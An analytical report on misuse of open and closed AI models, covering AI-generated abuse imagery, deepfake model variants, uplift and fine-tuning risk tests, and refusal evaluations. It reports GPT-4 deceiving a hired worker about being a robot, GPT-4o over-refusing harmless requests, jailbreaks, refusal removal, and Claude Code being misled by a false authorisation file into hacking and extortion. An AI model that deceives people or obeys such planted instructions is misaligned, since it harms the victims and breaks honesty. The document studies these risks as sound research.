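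The Internet Watch Foundation reported a record 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse for 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024 (*'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the number of still images, and its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports.

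| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse material | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | About 7,030 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 |

The approximate figures for 2024 follow from the 14 percent increase. If the two years are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third, and videos account for the whole rise. Stable Diffusion's original versions make still images, so the record total for 2025 is weak evidence about the August 2022 release.

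The count of still images could have fallen even if offenders made just as many. One report can lead to dozens of images, so a few large collections can change the total. Analysts also count an image only if they recognise it as AI-generated. Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026) explains that they rely partly on obvious mistakes in the picture, and better generators make fewer of those.

AI-generated images made up only 1 percent of the abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded in 2025. The IWF acknowledges in *Harm without limits* (2026) that it can't see private networks or offline computers, so the true number is certainly higher, although the same is true of photographs. The share also doesn't measure the harm very well. Analysts have found new AI-generated images of children whose real abuse ended years ago, including one who is now in her twenties. The IWF has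 also warned that investigators may waste time trying to rescue children who don't exist.

### Models made to depict real people

Other users adapted Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of particular adults. Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, studied Civitai, a site where people share variants, or altered versions, of image models. They found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Almost all of these variants were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Some of these people were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

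The second part of the study bears more directly on Stable Diffusion. The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants on Civitai and Hugging Face and recorded which were meant to depict real people. Each variant's name referred to either Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
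| Variants meant to depict a real person | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those variants on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux had been available for only about five months, yet its variants depicting real people had almost as many downloads as Stable Diffusion's. Uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai also jumped in the month Flux came out. A good part of the later growth therefore came from another company's release. Flux can't explain the earlier growth, because it did not exist for the first 21 months of the period.

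Across both models, about 96 percent of the variants depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people had consented. For ethical reasons, they did not generate pictures, so the study measures the supply of tools but not how many sexual images people made with them. Only 0.2 percent of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "nude", though 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit the variants themselves, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit labels.

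*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a very similar total of 33,804 variants designed to replicate identifiable people, about 15 percent of those in its dataset. This is a useful check on the Oxford count, but the two totals can't be added together because both studies drew on Civitai.

The Oxford study also shows that some control remains possible after weights are published. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" variants, so a site could noticeably reduce the supply by closing a few accounts. Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child abuse images, and the researchers found none on the site that aimed to produce realistic pictures of minors. Removing a variant doesn't stop people who already have a copy from using it, but it would make it harder for newcomers to find one.

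### How much to attribute to this release

The celebrity deepfakes of August 2022 are the easiest misuse to attribute to Stable Diffusion, because the reports name the model and the pictures appeared within days of the leak. The deepfakes don't show what the public release added, since the 4chan users already had the weights.

The evidence linking Stable Diffusion to child abuse images is less direct but still fairly strong. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a 2023 BBC report that offenders were using Stable Diffusion. The IWF's study that year found an "overwhelming consensus" on the dark web in favour of one open model. The public version of the study omits the model's name from offenders' comments about it, but elsewhere calls Stable Diffusion the leading open image generator.

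Stability AI's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* estimated that Stable Diffusion was behind up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images. If so, it would probably have been behind most of the abusive ones too, even if offenders had no preference for it. But offenders did prefer it, and they said this was because they could run it privately and nobody would block their requests. Both reasons follow from the decision to publish the weights, not from image quality.

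Criminal cases can identify a model more reliably, because police can examine the suspect's computer. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man, alleging that he had used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Such cases can show that this misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how often. The law also limits what they can reveal, because a US district court has ruled, according to *Harm without limits*, that the Constitution may protect the purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production.

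Without Stable Diffusion, some other group would probably have published a comparable model eventually, as Black Forest Labs later did. The release may therefore have brought the harm forward more than it increased the eventual total, but earlier harm still matters. If Stability AI had waited three months and released version 2.0 first, the first widely available open model of this quality would have been one that offenders found much harder to use. This is the strongest criticism of the decision, because the company could have waited and still released its model openly.

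Stability AI had promised a "safe and ethical release" and cited a licence that prohibited the exploitation of minors. People then used the model to exploit minors. If the company meant that its licence and filter would prevent serious misuse, it was wrong, but it never promised that the filter would stay on.

### Misuse of closed tools

People misuse closed tools too, and the sexual images of Taylor Swift probably involved at least one Microsoft product. But Microsoft was able to strengthen that product's safeguards after journalists exposed the problem. Stability AI could not do the same for copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

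Counts of reported abuse tend to make closed tools look worse than open ones, because no company sees what people generate on their own computers. Some websites that specialise in generating pornography may also run on open models. If so, misuse of these hosted services would partly be a consequence of publishing the weights. The IWF notes that such sites often use built-in models but doesn't identify the models.

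Offenders' own choices are better evidence. In 2023 some of them complained that online generators blocked their requests, and the IWF judged the safeguards of DALL-E and Midjourney highly effective against child abuse images. In its 2026 report, the IWF calls open models "the tool of choice for offenders" and describes dark web forums that ban members for trying to make such material with hosted tools, including xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that a company could trace the activity to a member. Hosting a model therefore seems to deter at least the offenders who care most about staying anonymous.

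It may deter teenagers much less. In the first half of 2026, children in Britain made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may not have involved AI, and the figures don't identify the tools. But a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate will probably use whatever is easiest, which for most pupils is an app or a website rather than a model they have to install.

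## Risk comparisons and fine-tuning tests for open language models

Stable Diffusion's defenders could argue that someone else would soon have published a similar model. Developers of open language models have made a more careful version of this argument, based on marginal risk, and some have tested it.

### The marginal-risk argument

In the simplest form of the calculation, the lab specifies a particular harm and the people likely to attempt it. It then measures how well those people do with existing tools and with the new model, and subtracts the first result from the second.

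Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a longer version of the risk comparison that also considers defences. For example, a model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little risk if spam filters catch the emails. They checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged six of the seven incomplete. They added that the incomplete studies weren't necessarily wrong, but couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

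The 25 authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which all have an interest in open models. But their method doesn't always favour open release. They concluded that open models had so far added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws, but considerably to the risk of fake sexual pictures.

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a risk comparison. Suppose a lab gives 100 novices a day to break into a practice computer network, and 30 succeed using its new model. The lab could compare that number with any of three baselines.

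| What the novices use instead | How many succeed | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 20 | 10 |
| The best open model already available | 28 | 2 |
| A leading closed chatbot, after a jailbreak | 34 | Nothing |

All three answers are correct, but they support different decisions. The comparison with the closed chatbot makes the lab look best and is the easiest to misuse, because it rests on the assumption that novices can jailbreak the chatbot without its owner noticing and banning them.

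The comparison with the best open model has a different weakness, which is that small increases can add up. Suppose every lab publishes a model if it adds fewer than three successes to that baseline. Five releases that add two each would all pass and raise the baseline from 28 to 38, but a single release that made the same increase would fail. A lab whose model fails can also wait for a competitor to publish a similar one, which raises the baseline.

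### Meta and the first Llama models

Meta introduced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use. The weights leaked in March. Kapoor and colleagues cite the leak as evidence that limits on who may use a model's weights are hard to enforce.

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, for commercial as well as research use. The leak of LLaMA's weights could not justify this, because Llama 2 was a new and better model. Meta also could not argue, as OpenAI had about GPT-2, that a couple of students might soon copy it. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, compared with about $50,000 for the Brown University copy of GPT-2. Few of the people Meta's critics were worried about could afford that, though large companies could.

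Meta's terms prohibited military use, espionage and the development of weapons. Like Stability AI, Meta had no way to see who was breaking them.

### The uplift studies for Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. By then it had better evidence, from two uplift studies it had run with human participants.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study on hacking. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each had an hour to attack a practice system with only the internet for help, then an hour to attack another of similar difficulty with Llama as well. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, such as scouting the network or exploiting a weakness.

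With Llama, the novices completed 22 percent more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6 percent fewer. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and Meta concluded that the model did not help significantly more than a search engine.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that people's results varied too much for the study to detect anything but large effects, so its finding is much weaker than "no uplift". A real improvement of 22 percent among novices would matter, and the study could neither confirm it nor rule it out. Everybody worked without Llama first, so practice may have made the model look more useful than it was. But some sessions may have run into participants' meetings, and the hurry could have hidden a benefit.

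Wan and colleagues also let Llama attack a Windows machine on its own. In 85 attempts, the model found open network ports but never exploited a weakness. The researchers had not fine-tuned it for hacking or tried more elaborate prompting, and they warned that attackers who did so might have more success.

To assess phishing risk, Wan and colleagues at Meta compared Llama with other models. They had each model try to talk a simulated victim into a security mistake, and four people rated a sample of the conversations for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 2.90 for OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for Llama and 1.53 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers inferred that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than the alternatives.

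Meta's conclusion would be weak if it rested on GPT-4 Turbo alone, because OpenAI can close a phisher's account. Llama was also a clear step up from Mixtral, an open model. The best support for the conclusion is that another open model, Alibaba's Qwen 2, did significantly better than Llama according to an automated grader. However, the victims in the test were language models, and real people may be harder or easier to fool.

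*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's other uplift study, on chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. A control group used only the internet, while the other teams also had Llama 3 with web search, scientific papers and tools for calculation. Specialists scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy and the chance of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall or in any subgroup, and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

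This study was better designed than the one on hacking because it had a separate control group and Meta had run a preliminary study to check that it would have enough participants. But the paper gives neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers can't tell how large an uplift the study might have missed. The study also measured what people can write in an afternoon, but a real plotter might spend months. The paper describes no attempt to fine-tune Llama for the task, although anyone who downloaded the weights could try.

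### The US government's conclusion in 2024

A week after Llama 3.1 came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open models that President Biden had requested the previous October. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of the models then available, saying there was "not sufficient evidence" on their marginal risks to justify restrictions.

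NTIA's finding was about the state of the evidence and did not establish that open models were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as calling it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits. NTIA also admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models, and it left open the possibility of restricting them.

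The conclusion depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. NTIA wanted evidence of added risk before it would support restrictions, and it found too little. A regulator that wanted evidence of safety before a release would also have found too little.

The evidence also varied by type of harm. In October 2024 Rishi Bommasani, who had helped write the marginal-risk framework, told Tech Brew (2024) that there was more evidence about voice-cloning scams than there had been a few months earlier. He said it was still unclear how well existing defences would cope with them.

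### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. It came in two sizes, and OpenAI ran its main safety tests on the larger one. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of other open models had mostly tested the version they released, even though an attacker can retrain it. So the team retrained gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could.

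OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained one copy on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI did not release either copy.

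The results show that refusals offer little protection once a lab publishes the weights. The standard model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that level. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get from a jailbroken closed model. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

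| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological weapons | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

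Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. A model generally better at long tasks might therefore have succeeded without special training.

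OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The company also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, though Wallace and colleagues accepted that it might do so slightly.

The researchers compared the worst case for gpt-oss with the ordinary performance of the Chinese models, which they had not retrained. This made the comparison stricter than it had to be and probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added.

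The open models available for comparison changed during the review. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran its own tests for OpenAI and found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model that it knew of at the time, by about three to five points on average. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tested both models itself, found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss, and used this to support its conclusion. Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss therefore came from two Chinese companies' decisions to release their models, while gpt-oss itself was no less capable than it had been a few weeks earlier.

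Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger in this and wrote that labs should also consider the absolute level of risk.

They also reported that, although OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half as a safeguard, the model did about as well on biology as a similar one trained without the cut. Stability AI had more success when it removed pornography from Stable Diffusion's training data, perhaps because it tried to remove all of it.

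### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a test whose questions were not available online, and training data on finding errors in lab procedures.

In one of the rejected recommendations, a reviewer suggested measuring how well a closed model and an open one would do in combination, which the marginal-risk comparison had left out. An attacker could ask a better closed model all the innocent-looking questions and use the open model only for the ones the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that the exercise would reveal little, because most of its test questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones and so closed models already answered nearly all of them. That was a fair point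 about the exercise, but it left open how much risk the combination could add. If closed models refuse the most dangerous steps, an open model could add a good deal of risk even if it is worse at everything else.

In its own account of the review, METR (2025) said it had made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders who saw the scores therefore could not check them against the standard OpenAI had applied.

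The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask what would happen if someone with more money than the imagined attacker retrained the model and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says it removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

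Despite these limits, this was much better evidence for an open release than a licence or a count of refusals, because OpenAI had tested what an attacker could do to the weights and published results, including some unflattering ones.

### Chinese military research with Llama

The best-documented prohibited use of an open language model involves researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a paper by six researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who had fine-tuned a Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They made ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Meta said that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised.

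It's unclear which Llama model the Chinese researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first LLaMA. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* also says Llama 2 but cites the paper on the first LLaMA. If the researchers used the first LLaMA, the leak of its weights may have mattered more than Meta's later decision to release Llama 2 openly.

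The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes two other projects that are more clearly linked to Llama 2. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used the model in a radar-jamming simulation and reported that it improved the system's scores by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO studied how the model could control simulated forces in training exercises.

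These projects show that Meta's licence did not keep its models out of military research, but not that the models were of much military use. ChatBIT's developers did not disclose whether anyone had put it into service. They reported that it beat Vicuna, another model based on Llama, but some of their tests measured how closely its wording matched reference answers, which is a poor guide to its military value.

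Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words or word fragments used to train other models. Pineau had an interest in playing the project down, and the comparison is unfair because fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch.

Meta's uplift studies for Llama 3.1 covered hacking and weapons of mass destruction, so they could not have predicted the model's use for routine staff work in a foreign army. Any advantage Llama gave the Chinese army was probably temporary, because by August 2025 the three open models that OpenAI chose as the strongest competitors to gpt-oss were all Chinese.

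### Altered models and criminal use

Reports of criminal and extremist use are mostly anecdotal. In May 2026 NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* described a member of a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around an AI model's safeguards, and another user recommended a free program that removes them.

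These are signs of intent, and the chat-room claim may have been a boast. NPR doesn't identify the model in either case, so neither is evidence for or against a particular lab's release. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues noted that dark-web sellers advertised AI tools for finding software flaws, but it was unclear whether those tools ran on open models.

There is better evidence that altered models have become easier to get. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had stripped of refusals using one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR quotes the head of an AI security company as saying that removing refusals once took a senior specialist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. The count of listings overstates the number of different models, because people often upload many variants of the same one, and it doesn't measure how many people misuse them. Some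 users, such as police officers who simulate terrorist plots, have good reasons to want a model that never refuses.

This affects how to read the earlier tests. OpenAI's assumption that an attacker could remove the refusals from gpt-oss was sound. It also assumed that only a well-funded expert could both remove them and add dangerous skills, but removing them now takes little money.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

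Newer open models have not become much harder to misuse. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that testers who spread an attack over a long conversation got past the safeguards of open models, including Qwen 3, in 26 to 93 percent of attempts.

Developers' safety practices also differ widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open models in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for releasing them. Under a marginal-risk test, one careless developer can affect everyone's decisions, because its model becomes the baseline for the others. If a company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, a careful competitor can then correctly show that its own equally dangerous model adds no further risk.

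According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. It adds that even a good comparison at release can't show how much harm will follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains easy to jailbreak, and later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further. The framework therefore proposes that developers decide in advance what would trigger a new comparison.

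Findings about models' hacking ability have become outdated especially fast. In 2024 Llama could not exploit a weakness in a Windows machine, and in 2025 no model that OpenAI tested could complete a simulated network attack unaided. NPR reported that by May 2026 the best closed models were becoming good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and that open models were less than a year behind. A lab can't use the earlier results to justify a release now, even if they were correct at the time.

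### Why misuse of downloaded models is seldom seen

Meta and OpenAI can't count misuse of Llama or gpt-oss when people run the models on their own computers. Some users rent computing power from a cloud company instead, but that company may not know which model they are running. Specialised hosting services do know which models their customers use. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these services on monitoring, although a cautious criminal would avoid them.

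Victims rarely notice when a downloaded model wrote a fraudulent email, because it looks much like any other. Investigators of abuse images could read offenders' discussions of their favourite image generator, but fraudsters have less reason to discuss their tools in public, and text contains fewer clues than images about how it was made.

The most reliable evidence would come from a seized computer, but that requires the police to catch the criminal, search for a language model and publish what they find. Suppose 200 fraudsters use a particular downloaded model. The police seize the computers of one in 50 and publicly identify the model in a quarter of those cases. On average, one case would become public, but the chance that none would is still more than one in three. A lack of known cases would therefore be unsurprising even if there were 200 fraudsters.

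A lack of reported abuse isn't evidence of hidden abuse. Critics of open release sometimes point out, correctly, that nobody can see what people do with downloaded models, but we can't infer from this how many people use them to commit crimes.

People would notice a biological attack even if they never learned which model had helped. But such attacks were very rare before chatbots existed. Suppose the world could expect one every 50 years, and an open model doubled the rate to one every 25 years. The chance of going two years without an attack would fall only from about 96 percent to 92 percent. The lack of an attack since the release of Llama 3.1 would therefore be weak support for Meta's claim of low risk. The same is true of OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss, which has been public for less time.

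## Refusal tests before the general release of chat models

Refusal tests are a better guide to what the public will get from a hosted chatbot than from a downloadable model, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. When OpenAI and Anthropic opened their first chat models to the public between November 2022 and July 2023, most of the safety figures they published came from refusal tests, though they did not cite such tests at every step.

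| Date | Who gained access | Safety evidence the lab cited |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Anyone who signed up for ChatGPT | Lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, without figures |
| 14 March 2023 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers and some developers, to GPT-4 | Expert red-teaming and refusal rates |
| 14 March 2023 | Businesses that requested Claude | A closed trial with partner companies |
| 6 July 2023 | Developers who had already paid for OpenAI's API, to GPT-4 | None |
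| 11 July 2023 | Anyone in the United States or Britain, to Claude 2 | A refusal test |

### ChatGPT and learning from public use

ChatGPT was a free "research preview" built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) credited its safeguards partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The company reported "substantial reductions" in harmful output but gave no numbers. It admitted that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that its content filter would miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. It asked users to report bad answers and offered API credits worth up to $500 in a feedback contest.

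OpenAI wanted the public to find problems its staff had missed. A few months later, its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that laboratory testing can't predict all the ways people will abuse a model, so a lab should release it to a "steadily broadening group of people", watch what they do and improve the safeguards as it goes. OpenAI later put this more strongly, writing that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

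Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI had found with GPT-3 that misuse often differed from what its staff had feared most. Public use also supplied material for better safeguards, because most of the requests OpenAI used to teach GPT-4 when to refuse came from its existing users, with their consent.

But the argument holds only if the lab controls how fast the group of users grows, and OpenAI didn't control this with ChatGPT. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The launch was so low-key that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had happened.

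Learning from public use also means that somebody has to suffer a harm before the lab can learn from it, and the lab learns only from harms it notices. OpenAI did not name a level of harm at which it would stop widening access, so it could treat any incident as a useful lesson rather than as evidence against the policy.

### The tests of GPT-4

OpenAI published much more about GPT-4, which it tested and adjusted for over six months before release. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes how more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as biosecurity, hacking, disinformation and healthcare, tried to get harmful results from early versions.

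The experts found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research on weapons compared with a search engine, although its answers were often too vague to use or contained errors. It could write realistic phishing emails if the user supplied background on the target. The experts thought it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. It was much worse at hacking. It could explain flaws in short programs but was poor at exploiting them, and it was no better than existing tools at scouting or moving through a network.

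OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts in this exercise had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that it had built and tested its safeguards mainly in English. The experts also worked with precursors of the released model. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, though they had tested similar versions earlier.

The company then measured refusals. It assembled prompts designed to elicit forbidden content, such as hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with crimes, and had classifiers and people judge the answers. It reported three main comparisons with GPT-3.5:

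- GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content.
- It followed OpenAI's policy 29 percent more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, where a flat refusal may be the wrong answer.
- It produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, against 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5, when asked to continue sentence fragments from a public collection.

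The 82 percent is a reduction relative to GPT-3.5's rate. GPT-4 would have answered about seven of every 100 forbidden requests if GPT-3.5 had answered 40, and about two if GPT-3.5 had answered 10. OpenAI described the prompts as challenging, so neither model's failure rate on them applies to ordinary use. The card's main text does not give the number of prompts. OpenAI qualified the 82 percent with the words "on our internal evaluations" on its product page, but not in its April 2023 statement on safety.

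A refusal score can change a great deal with the choice of prompts, and a lab could truthfully publish a high or a low one for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of a standard set of forbidden requests and 17 percent of a harder set. GPT-4o also refused 29 percent of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, so part of a good refusal score can come from refusing too much.

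GPT-4's training may also have inflated its results. OpenAI used a classifier to reward the model for refusing harmful prompts, then tested it on similar prompts. This is a fair check of whether the training worked, but a weak test of how the model would handle requests unlike those in its training.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that attacks through system messages were one of the most effective ways to "break" the model at the time. A system message is a set of standing instructions that developers using the API can give the model before the user's first words. In one example, a system message instructed the model to adopt a misogynist's views "for academic purposes", and the model did.

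Four months later, on 6 July, the company let many more developers write system messages for GPT-4, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). In OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the company said that millions of developers had asked for access. It first admitted those with a history of successful payments, though many fraudsters can also pay, and said that later increases in usage limits would depend on computing capacity. It cited no safety test and did not mention the attacks.

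### The first releases of Claude

Anthropic began more cautiously, testing its chatbot, Claude, in a closed trial with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo before offering it to businesses that requested access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) relied on customers' impressions that the model was "much less likely to produce harmful outputs", presumably than its competitors. Tens of thousands of people joined a waiting list, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic quietly expands access to Claude private alpha at open source event*. Like GPT-3's private beta, the closed trial was unlikely to attract hostile users.

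When Anthropic opened a public website in July 2023, its *Claude 2* (2023) reported that the new model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on a large set of harmful prompts. An automated system scored the answers, and staff regularly checked its results. "2x better" probably means that Claude 2 gave half as many harmful answers, but the announcement gives neither model's rate, so readers can't tell whether harmful answers were still common.

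The announcement also warned against using AI assistants "where physical or mental health and well-being are involved". Anthropic had no practical way to enforce this on a website open to everyone in two countries. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described a separate effort to test for dangers to national security, including work with biosecurity experts.

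### What single prompts leave out

A refusal rate on single prompts shows roughly how often a model refuses when someone asks directly for something forbidden. This is useful because many people who act on impulse will ask directly and give up if the model refuses. But the test can't measure misuse in which no single request looks forbidden.

Many of the requests that scammers make of chat models look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and compile daily reports on their victims. Some gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. In another scheme, fake law firms offered to recover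 money that people had lost to earlier fraud, and they used ChatGPT mostly for translation. A model that refused to translate letters from lawyers would be useless to many honest people.

Longer conversations also give a model more chances to produce a harmful answer. Suppose a model answers 1 percent of messages on a dangerous subject harmfully, and each answer is independent of the others. A person who sends 200 such messages has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The real risk could be lower or higher, because earlier messages influence later answers.

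Refusal tests are least informative about models that use tools, such as those for searching the web or running commands on a computer. The command to scan a network for weaknesses is the same whether the network belongs to the user or to a hospital the user is stealing from. Whether the model should refuse depends on who owns the network, and usually the only evidence of that is the user's own claim.

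OpenAI ran some experiments with tools before it released GPT-4. One red-teamer connected the model to chemistry software and a supplier's catalogue, and used it to find purchasable substitutes for a leukaemia drug. The same method might have found substitutes for a dangerous compound. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money. The model could not, but when a hired worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The centre did not have the final version and could not fine-tune the models it tested. OpenAI therefore understood that tools changed the risk, but the 82 percent figure did not measure that change.

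### Three operations that used Claude

By 2025 hackers were using chat models mainly through such tools. Anthropic has described three large operations in which attackers used Claude, often through Claude Code, an agent that can write programs and run commands by itself.

| | Data extortion | Chinese espionage | Russian-linked espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account | August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
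| Organisations | At least 17 potentially affected in a month | About 30 targeted, a handful breached | More than 20 targeted |
| Who detected the misuse of Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When | June 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 |
| How long it had been going on | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In the extortion case, a single criminal attacked hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the attacker gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that falsely presented the work as authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the attacker break in, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also studied the victims' finances and suggested how much to demand.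 In the ransom notes, the attacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more.

Anthropic concluded that one person had achieved what would normally take a team. This is plausible, given the number of victims and the variety of tasks, but the company had no comparison with what the same criminal could have done without Claude.

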